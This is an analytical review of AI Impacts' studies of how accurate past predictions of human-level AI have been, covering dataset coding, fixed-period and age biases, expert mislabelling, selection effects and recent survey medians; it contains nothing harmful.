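# AI Impacts' studies of the accuracy of past AI predictions

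## The collection of predictions and how it was coded

In 2015 and 2016 AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, published a set of web pages on how much to trust predictions of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly what a human mind can do. The group cleaned up a collection of public predictions that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had analysed in 2012 and used it to test some common suspicions about forecasters, including that they always put human-level AI about twenty years away, that they put it just before their own deaths, and that those who make public predictions are mostly people who expect it soon. Each test starts from a spreadsheet in which someone has converted loosely worded remarks into years, so the reliability of the results depends on how well that was done.

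Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in using structured arguments to rank charitable causes, and they turned to AI risk when they noticed how little research had been done on considerations that mattered to many decisions, including their own. Most readers now know the group for its surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The pages on past predictions are earlier and much more modest. They were posted on the AI Impacts site under Grace's account, and the page describing the data is dated 20 May 2015 (AI Impacts, 2015). In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) added that the 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread column.

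AI Impacts studied past predictions of human-level AI because there was little other evidence about when it would arrive. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) observed that recent surveys put human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, with a one-in-ten chance in the 2020s. She found these dates worryingly close if the respondents meant machines that could replace most workers. She did not trust the predictions much, but she expected them to be somewhat informative and thought that several of the usual reasons for dismissing them were weak. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, relied heavily on the group's work in its own report on AI timelines.

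### Gathering the statements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned and paid for the original collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions made since 1950. The number is large because Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, counted anything that narrows what one expects of the future as a prediction. This included philosophical arguments, plans, and scenarios, which they treated as conditional predictions (for example, if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment follows). Only 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI, and these timeline predictions make up the MIRI dataset.

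Undated statements had to be left out, but this biased the collection. Armstrong pointed out in his first post on the data, *AI timeline predictions*, that people in the early decades of computing were quite willing to say that AI was impossible. The dataset excludes those opinions because they give no date, but it includes later sceptics, who more often gave one, such as "in a century or two". The early part of the dataset therefore looks more optimistic than opinion at the time was.

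The sample is also narrow, and its 95 statements probably represent considerably fewer than 95 independent opinions. Open Philanthropy (2016) estimated that about 70% of the individual forecasts it had graphed came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In an online discussion of the 2012 paper *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, one participant had the impression that predictors very rarely cite each other, but another replied that they may well have read the same things anyway.

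Very few of the statements took the convenient form of a year with a 50% probability attached. Armstrong went through them and reduced each to a single "median" year, by criteria that Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, set out in full:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- For a survey of experts, he took the median expert.
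- For a date attached to something a little different, such as partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used the date as it stood if there was no other estimate. He reasoned that the list held about as many of one as of the other, and not many of either.

That left phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end-date. For these, he read extracts and made a judgement call. He also kept his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he no longer stood by it. He released the full data along with a copy that omitted his estimates, and asked readers to make their own, preferably after fixing their criteria.

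### What AI Impacts changed

AI Impacts more or less took up that invitation, starting by editing the list of statements. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the changes. By September 2014 Grace was using the new version in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

AI Impacts removed summary results from large surveys, because a survey median and one person's public remark are different kinds of data. Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers in the early 1970s had counted as a single prediction. AI Impacts also removed duplicates and repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years. Grace names Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec as people who each appear at least twice in the original list. AI Impacts also dropped entries that did not seem to concern general AI, and some that seemed to come from biased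 collection that nobody could correct for. It then added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

That left 65 predictions. According to *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015), these were all the public predictions AI Impacts knew of that were made outside surveys. It knew of around 1,300 in total, 888 of them from one informal online poll. The deleted entries remain on a separate sheet, most with a reason, so a reader who disagrees can restore them.

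The edits removed about a third of the entries but left the median of Armstrong's "median" years at 2030. AI Impacts did not rerun Armstrong and Sotala's analyses on the shorter list, partly because those findings were qualitative. Whether two graphs look different is a matter of judgement, so a different result might have come from having different people judge them rather than from the change in data.

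### Two ways of turning a remark into a year

The group also replaced the single "median" year with two numbers. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year by which a statement implies that it is still less likely than not. Some statements yield only one of these numbers. The following three examples show how remarks would be coded if they had been made in 2012.

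| Statement | Armstrong's "median" | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "No AI by 2080" | 2080, the only year on offer | none | 2080 |
| "AI within about 100 years" | 2062 as a range, 2112 as an end-date | 2112 | none |

The first remark is coded the same way under both methods. Armstrong's published criteria do not cover a purely negative claim like the second, but he only ever chose a date the speaker had given or the midpoint of a range, so the only date available is 2080. That is surely too early for a speaker who has only ruled out the years up to then. Under the newer coding, 2080 counts as a maxIY, and the speaker is left out of the minPY figures.

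The third remark is where Armstrong's method can go badly wrong. Someone who says "in about 100 years" gets 2112, and someone who says "within about 100 years" may get 2062, though the two speakers probably do not disagree by half a century. The minPY coding gives both of them 2112. It has a failing of its own, however, which AI Impacts illustrated with a person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000. The spreadsheet then holds a minPY of 3000, and it is easy to forget that the speaker expected AI far sooner. (Taking the midpoint would give 2506, which is hardly better.)

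The year at which a speaker would give even odds lies between their maxIY and their minPY. If a statement gives only one of these, the range is open on the other side. A minPY also depends on the question. For example, someone who privately expects AI by 2020, and agrees when asked whether it will exist in 2060, gets a minPY of 2060. A graph of minPY dates therefore shows the latest possible even-odds dates, and the true curve lies somewhere to its left. The caption of a graph on two of the June 2015 pages swaps the labels for minPY and maxIY.

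Neither method corrects for speakers who have different events in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes two of the researchers Kruel interviewed. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the principles people do, without necessarily matching their behaviour or abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. These two events could easily happen decades apart, but the spreadsheet records both as "AI".

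Across the whole collection the codings give these figures:

| | Armstrong's "median", original 95 | Armstrong's "median", after edits | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

The choice of coding changes the medians by at most seven years. AI Impacts called the means fairly meaningless because a few extreme outliers dominate them. One prediction from 2012 gave the year 3012. In a list of about 65, a single entry that late raises the mean by about fifteen years and barely changes the median. The minPY and maxIY means are both 2067, but this is not evidence that the two measures agree.

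Even the medians need some care to interpret, because they combine predictions from the 1950s with ones from 2012. For predictions made since 2000, the median minPY is 2042, five years later than for the full set.

### Patterns and outcomes

Armstrong and Sotala could check only 15 of their 95 predictions against what had happened, and most of those 15 dated from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. All 15 had failed. They could hardly have succeeded, because until human-level AI exists, any prediction whose date has passed was too early. A prediction that is much too late cannot be shown wrong until human-level AI arrives. The record up to 2015 could therefore show that some forecasters' dates were too early, but it could not show that anyone was right, or compare forecasters who were too early with those who were too late. Every median in the table above is later than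 2026.

The studies mostly look at how widely the predictions spread, how far ahead they fall, and whether that changes with time or with the speaker. The predictions range over a century or so, and if human-level AI is one event, two people who date it fifty years apart cannot both be right. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. AI Impacts agreed that many individual predictions must be off by decades, but held that the collection as a whole might still be informative. That seems right, because the middle of the distribution is still usable if the errors scatter on both sides of the truth. It is not usable if they all lean one way, and we cannot tell which is the case from the spread alone.

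Stability over time is harder to interpret. If people in 2010 name the same number of years as people did in 1970, they may have learned nothing in between, which would count against them. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that some reasonable beliefs also give the same answer after time has passed. Suppose someone believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The median wait they expect is about twenty years, and after a decade without human-level AI it is still about twenty years. They could repeat the same prediction all their life without being biased.

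Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead the dates in failed predictions had been, and found that the graph resembled the one for all predictions (dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common). They inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are not a representative sample of old predictions, because those with nearer dates can fail sooner.

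Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Short periods are therefore more common among the failures than among the predictions as a whole. If predictions made in 2010 are added, the full collection will have the same proportions as the failures only if the new forecasters favour short periods much more than their predecessors did, for example with six predictions of ten years, three of twenty and none of thirty. A close match between failed predictions and all predictions is thus a sign that old and new forecasters differ, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

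The distortion is not slight in the MIRI dataset, because the typical prediction covers around twenty years, about the same as the gaps between the times when people made the predictions. Comparing old forecasters with new ones requires sorting the predictions by the year people made them, and AI Impacts did so with 2000 as the dividing line.

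## Whether human-level AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away

Sorting predictions by date also tests the best-known complaint about AI forecasts, that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. AI Impacts calls this supposed habit fixed period bias. Armstrong and Sotala reported the usual explanation, which is that researchers who predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years get credit for working on something that will matter, and nobody can prove the date wrong during their current careers.

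Many predictions that AI is about twenty years away would not by themselves show such a bias, since that may be what the evidence suggests to the people making them. The predicted time until AI would also have to stay about the same while the evidence changed.

### How strongly the dates cluster

Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the 95 original predictions to experts. They found that 21 of these (34%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The expert label is unreliable, so the combined figure of 34 out of 95 (36%) is safer. If predictions were spread evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would fall in a ten-year window. The predictions do cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, but guesses about almost anything cluster around some typical value. In their analysis, Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for such dates, but in their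 conclusion they made the stronger claim that experts were "systematically preferring" them.

Some of the bump may come from Armstrong using the midpoints of predicted ranges. If he read "within forty years" as a range, he would have recorded it as twenty years.

In 2016, after Grace had found the error in the expert label, Armstrong did a recount on AI Impacts' edited list. He used the four groups into which AI Impacts had sorted the speakers, and the minPY dates, which do not halve phrases like that one. Grace published his figures with her post on the error:

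| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The 36% for all speakers is the same as in 2012, but the window is now fifteen years wide instead of ten. The average share per year of the window fell from 3.6 percentage points to 2.4, so the predictions are less tightly clustered in the edited data than in the original.

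Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but still saw a clear tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others choosing that window. If those counts are right, almost as many of the other AI researchers (five) chose dates more than 75 years away. The data don't clearly support the career motive either. It should apply to AI researchers at least as much as to futurists, yet a larger share of futurists chose the window, though with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

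AI Impacts concluded that there is weak evidence of a tendency to predict around twenty years, and little evidence that a bias produces it.

### Whether the distance has stayed the same

If all forecasters predicted human-level AI for the same year, say 2040, someone writing in 1980 would have put it 60 years away, and someone writing in 2010 would have put it 30 years away. The correlation between the date of a prediction and how far ahead it placed human-level AI would then be strongly negative. If forecasters instead always put it about the same number of years away, the correlation would be near zero.

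AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which is much closer to the second case. The distances barely changed with time, and if anything they grew. Even that slight growth may come largely from one outlier, a 2012 prediction that gave the year 3012. The medians are consistent with this. AI Impacts' dataset page gives a median minPY of 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042, 18 years later, for those made since.

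AI Impacts also compared the shares of earlier and later forecasters who expected human-level AI within a given number of years. The largest gap between the two shares was about 15 percentage points, which AI Impacts correctly judged fairly likely to arise by chance. But a sizeable change in people's views could have gone undetected, because the samples were small. The group counts on the dataset page add up to 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from later. With samples of that size, the standard test for a difference between two distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) requires a gap of nearly 40 points to reach the usual 5% level. Views also had little time to change, because most of the people in the dataset made their predictions within twenty years of one another.

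The similarity is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' point that the match between failed predictions and the full list suggests old and new forecasters differ. AI Impacts acknowledged this and relied on the direct comparison of old and new predictions, which it took as some evidence against current methods if the earlier ones had been unsuccessful.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that 15 failed predictions are too few to show the mismatch. Suppose the forecasters in the earlier example keep dividing evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years. Half of the failures would then be ten-year predictions, a third twenty-year and a sixth thirty-year. Out of 15 failures, that is seven or eight, five, and two or three, compared with five of each if the failures matched the full list. Nobody could reliably tell these distributions apart by looking at a bar chart, which is how Armstrong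 and Sotala compared them. Their graph is therefore poor evidence about whether recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes or have changed.

The oldest predictions do look different. All six from before 1980 fall below the median distance of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the chance that all six would is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. (The chance that all six would fall together on either side of the median is 3.1%.) This calculation treats the six as independent, which is doubtful for a field as small as AI was then. The count is also uncertain. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted eleven predictions from before 1980, so the result may depend on which early remarks were kept during editing or could be given a minPY.

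If the pattern is real, it counts against fixed period bias in its literal form, because forecasters would have first predicted short periods and later predicted longer ones.

### Michie's poll of 1972

There is a much larger sample of early opinion, and it does not look especially optimistic. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie's paper gives little detail about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Sixty-three people answered the question about human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Sotala's behalf, lists their answers:

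| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years. Twenty years was one of the options, but nearly three-quarters of respondents chose a later one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers have always predicted human-level AI in twenty years, as Grace concluded. She thought researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days but soon moved to views similar to today's.

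The 1972 respondents were, if anything, more cautious than later ones. AI Impacts compared Michie's poll with ten surveys made since 2005. The poll's median prediction was the third most distant of the eleven, and the later medians were commonly twenty to forty years away.

The poll's main weakness is that it offered no option between 20 and 50 years. But if people picked the nearest option, an answer of 50 meant about 35 years or more, so the true median was at least 35 years, which is still longer than the 30-year median in the MIRI dataset. To check whether the difference came only from how the answers were grouped, Sotala also sorted the MIRI predictions into Michie's categories. The polled experts still looked clearly more pessimistic than the people who had made public predictions. Part of that difference may come from who chooses to speak in public.

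When Grace wrote in 2015, most of these answers could still have been right. The fifty years ended in 2022 without human-level AI, so 37 of the 63 respondents, including the median one, predicted it too early. The 26 who said more than fifty years may still be right.

### Why a constant distance can be reasonable

Even if forecasters since about 1980 have kept predicting human-level AI about the same number of years ahead, AI Impacts considered this only weak evidence against their accuracy, because someone who believes in a fixed yearly chance of success will always predict the same wait. If that chance is p, the median wait is the number of years n for which (1 − p)ⁿ = ½. The 3.4% chance in the earlier example gives a median wait of about twenty years, and 2.3% gives about thirty.

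Such a belief makes most sense for someone who is sure of the yearly chance of success, and it is not obvious why anyone would be. Someone who is unsure should lower their estimate of that chance as years pass without success. A simple way to do this is to use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After t years without success, it gives a median further wait of t + 1 years. Counting from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, the rule gives a wait of 17 years in 1972 and 57 years in 2012. On this view, the predicted wait should have grown, so a constant one looks too optimistic.

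But forecasters who see machines doing more each year have reason to shorten their estimates, and this could roughly cancel the lengthening. So a forecaster who paid close attention to both effects might have said "about twenty years" in 1985 and again in 2005. A reader cannot tell from the dates alone whether a forecaster reasoned this way or always says twenty years out of habit.

### Survey medians from 2016 to 2026

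Asking similar people the same question several times is more informative, because it shows whether the predicted number of years until human-level AI changes as the evidence changes. AI Impacts has done this with the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.

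The most recent comparable figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026.

| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
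|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP 2026, experts | 2050 | 24 |
| LEAP 2026, superforecasters | 2047 | 21 |

Fixed period bias does not fit the three ESPAI rows. Between 2016 and 2022 the median date hardly moved, so the distance shrank by about a year per year, as it would if researchers had a particular year in mind. The distance then fell by 14 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but this does not seem to explain the drop, because researchers from the added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. The form of the question matters a good deal (in 2023 one version gave 17 years and another 34), but even 34 years is shorter than the combined figure for 2022.

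The step from 2023 to 2026 looks more like the old complaint. Three years went by, AI improved quickly, and experts still put the event 24 years away. However, the two surveys asked different people about different events. LEAP asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

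- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks involved.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Leaving out physical work and setting a looser limit on cost should make the date earlier than ESPAI's. Waiting for a commercial product, and for most of a panel to agree about it, should make the date later. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

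LEAP's median is also conditional in a way that ESPAI's is not. The experts gave 2050 on the assumption that the panel will reach this agreement before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this happens around 2057, about 31 years ahead. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, but it shows that the two 24-year figures match partly because of how LEAP put the question.

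Other recent forecasts are far shorter. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030, only five years ahead, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 90% of them expected it by 2040, and describes them, with some admitted simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

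In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. This is the earliest plausible date, so it cannot go in the table beside the medians. Under AI Impacts' coding, it would yield neither a minPY nor a maxIY.

The gap between five years and 24 years is larger than any change from one ESPAI survey to the next. Differences in definition probably account for some of it, but much of it must come from who answered. We cannot use past success to decide which group to believe, because experts have no track record at predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

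## Whether age, expertise and selection shape the dates

Even when forecasters have no track record, we can ask whether something other than evidence has influenced their dates. They may hope that AI will arrive in time to save them from dying, or they may have joined the field because they were already optimistic about it. It also matters whether experts know anything about AI timelines that other people don't. The 2012 result on this question turned out to be based on a mistake.

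### Age and the Maes-Garreau law

The Maes-Garreau law is the suspicion that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives. It goes back to a talk that Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave in Linz in 1993. Some of Maes's colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers ("uploading"). Maes collected public predictions of when this would become possible and plotted them alongside the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks, who worked with Maes, later wrote that the years matched for every forecaster. Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check how many people the plot included or how close the match was.

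Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, generalized the story into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on the blog The Technium. The law is also named after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity, the moment when the first superhuman AI appears, and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime if everyone lived to 100. Half is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, especially when the assumed lifespan is so long.

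Kelly's wording requires only that the predicted date fall within the forecaster's lifetime, but the later tests were of Maes's stronger pattern, in which the date falls near the end of that lifetime. If people expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should put human-level AI 50 years away and a 70-year-old 10 years away, so the correlation between age and predicted years to human-level AI should be close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in the MIRI dataset.

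A single distant prediction, such as the one for the year 3012, could keep this test from detecting the law, so the result isn't decisive. If sixty people obeyed the law exactly and their ages had a standard deviation of 15 years, adding one person of average age who put AI a thousand years away would change the correlation from −1 to about −0.12.

Counting how many dates fall near the forecaster's expected death avoids this problem. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. In an earlier count, which Armstrong reported in *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala used one prediction per person and a life expectancy of 80, and found 6 out of 37 (16%). In Sotala's list, 29 of the 37 dates lie between 41 years before the expected death and 34 years after it. If those 29 were spread evenly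 over that range, about four would fall within five years of the expected death, so six is only slightly more than chance would produce.

Armstrong thought fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes. But if people of all ages tend to say "about thirty years", fifty-year-olds will name a date around the year they turn 80 even if they aren't considering their own lifespans. A similar coincidence weakens Kelly's observation that the average predicted date for the singularity was 2040, when most baby boomers would be dead.

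The 2016 ESPAI surveyed a larger and less self-selected group, and 352 machine learning researchers answered at least part of it. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) analysed the answers by years since starting a PhD, which is a rough stand-in for age. Under the Maes-Garreau law, senior researchers should predict shorter waits. Their predicted waits were if anything slightly longer, by about 10% for each standard deviation of seniority, and this difference was well within what chance could produce.

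The weaker claim, that people predict AI will arrive at some point in their lifetimes, is harder to dismiss because it could be true even if predictions had no correlation with age. If everyone said fifteen years, for example, nearly all of them would expect to live to see it. Sotala found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's expected lifetime, or 19 of 46 when counting only each person's earliest prediction. So many people in the dataset expected to see human-level AI, but fewer than half. A higher share would not have proved wishful thinking, since a 30-year-old with excellent reasons to expect AI in thirty years would also expect to be alive for it.

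Maes may still have been right about uploading. AI Impacts pointed out that the supposed motive is to avoid death, which uploading would do fairly directly and human-level AI would not. I would not give this distinction too much weight, because the believers Kelly described expected the first superhuman AI to develop uploading immediately. Anyone who expects that has the same reason to hope for early AI.

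AI Impacts took the law's failure as evidence against wishful thinking more generally. This evidence is fairly weak, because people can want AI soon for reasons unrelated to their age. AI Impacts also suggested testing whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

### The mislabelled experts

Armstrong and Sotala concluded in a 2012 paper that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace looked for the data behind this in 2016, but the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper.

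"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition, and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An expert who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others who appear more than once in the list counted as both experts and non-experts, because they gave reasons for only some of their predictions. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as experts.

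Grace judged about ten of the 95 entries to be obviously in the wrong group, and another thirty to be doubtful for other reasons. Ten errors alone would not erase a real difference: if five experts were among the 33 entries classed as non-experts, and five non-experts among the 62 classed as experts, the gap between the averages would shrink by about a quarter. But the thirty doubtful entries could obscure it much more, and nobody reran the comparison with everyone correctly classified, so it remains unclear whether the two groups differ.

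Sotala accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding about what the coding meant. However, he argued that the paper's broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines, had other support: experts disagree widely with each other, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area is very hard to develop. The failed predictions are weak evidence, because only dates that were too early could have failed so far. But the psychological argument doesn't depend on the dataset, so the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it.

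### Conditions for expert skill

Armstrong and Sotala drew this argument from work by Shanteau and by Kahneman and Klein on when experts perform well. Experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, and find out quickly whether they were right. They do badly on unique problems with little or no feedback. Predicting human-level AI has nearly all the bad features. It concerns a machine that nobody has seen, and most forecasters will never learn how accurate they were, or will learn too late to improve. The only clearly favourable condition Armstrong and Sotala found was that everyone expects some errors.

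Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs new ideas. People can estimate reasonably well how long steady work will take (video games usually come out near their planned dates), but they have little basis for estimating when someone will have an idea. Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This argument works only if no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to argue that none were.

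All this gives us reason to expect large errors from experts, but not to think that non-experts would do as well, since they face the same conditions and know less about AI. Armstrong and Sotala themselves noted that every caveat about experts also applies to non-experts, whom we have no reason to trust in the first place. The evidence that expertise added nothing came from the mistaken comparison, and even a correct version would have compared predicted dates rather than accuracy.

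### Optimism among AGI researchers

A better guide to differences between groups is AI Impacts' own sorting of the speakers by what they appeared to work on. An AGI researcher here is someone who works directly on general, human-like machine intelligence. These are the median minPY dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Number of people | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
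| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The most useful comparison is between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, whose median predicted dates are 18 years apart. AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier in the period, which could account for some of the gap. The figures for futurists and others are barely usable because, with only six people in a group, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the earliest answer to the latest.

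Other surveys support the AGI researchers' optimism but not the pessimism of "others". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked when there would be a 50% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among 200 AI researchers, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among readers of the news site The Conversation. The non-experts' median was more than two decades earlier than the experts', the reverse of the order in the MIRI dataset. These readers had just finished an article about an AI beating top poker players, which may have attracted people who were already impressed by AI or made its readers more impressed.

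Walsh also discussed Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey of 170 people, 72 of whom had attended an AGI conference. These attendees gave earlier dates than the other respondents. They also had a higher response rate, 64% against 31% overall, which pulled the survey's combined median earlier.

*Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes this kind of optimism to who enters the field. A person's view of AI timelines depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as a hopeful temperament. Someone who already thinks human-level AI is achievable soon has more reason to work on it. AGI researchers would then tend to give early dates even if their work taught them nothing about timing.

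Suppose 100 AI researchers predict an average date of 2050, and the ten most optimistic, who average 2032, go into AGI research. The other 90 average 2052. Of the 20-year gap between the groups, 18 years come from the AGI researchers being earlier than the overall average, and only two from the others being later. AI Impacts therefore attributed most of the bias to the smaller group.

AI and AGI researchers supply most of the predictions, so the overall average doesn't count everyone's opinion equally. They made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. AI Impacts concluded that predictions as a whole were probably too early by decades.

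I think "decades" is too confident. AI Impacts acknowledged that knowledge could explain the differences, since AGI researchers may have seen signs of progress that other AI researchers missed. It treated the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, but that holds only if knowledge does not make forecasts later. If learning about AI's difficulties adds ten years to a forecast and selection subtracts thirty, the gap is only twenty years, which understates the bias. But if AGI researchers do know more, there may be little bias to correct.

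The 2016 ESPAI gives some reason to doubt that differences in knowledge explain most disagreements. Neither citations nor seniority predicted a researcher's dates, but where they had studied as undergraduates did. Those who studied in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. This is more than twice the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and it is hard to see how differences in technical knowledge could produce it.

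### How early dates get published

People who expect human-level AI soon may also be more likely to publish their predictions, for several reasons that AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives. Someone who expects it in ten years will probably find it more urgent to discuss than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers like alarming claims. Writers also tend to state beliefs they think will surprise readers. This leaves out people with ordinary views, though it could favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

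Even when both sides speak, a collector can record only one. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, set out the rules. The original MIRI dataset counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and ignored Kapor's. (The bet is still open. Forecasters answering a question by Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have given Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.)

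AI Impacts' newer coding records both men's predictions, but this only partly solves the problem. Kurzweil's claim has a minPY of 2029, while Kapor's has only a maxIY of 2029, so Kapor's is still missing from any median based on minPY alone, including the group medians above.

The original dataset also contained several predictions of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors had recorded only the people who chose 70 years. Collecting opinions this way would produce predictions of 70 years from almost any group.

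Some omissions are much harder to spot. AI Impacts imagined ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five will have no reason to, so someone who collects predictions from all ten books will find only dates before 2050.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found similar problems in the early record. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, but gave no year that could be entered in a dataset. One of the most quoted early dates may not be genuine. In a 1970 Life magazine article, Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser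 found several plain errors elsewhere in the article.

### Public statements compared with surveys

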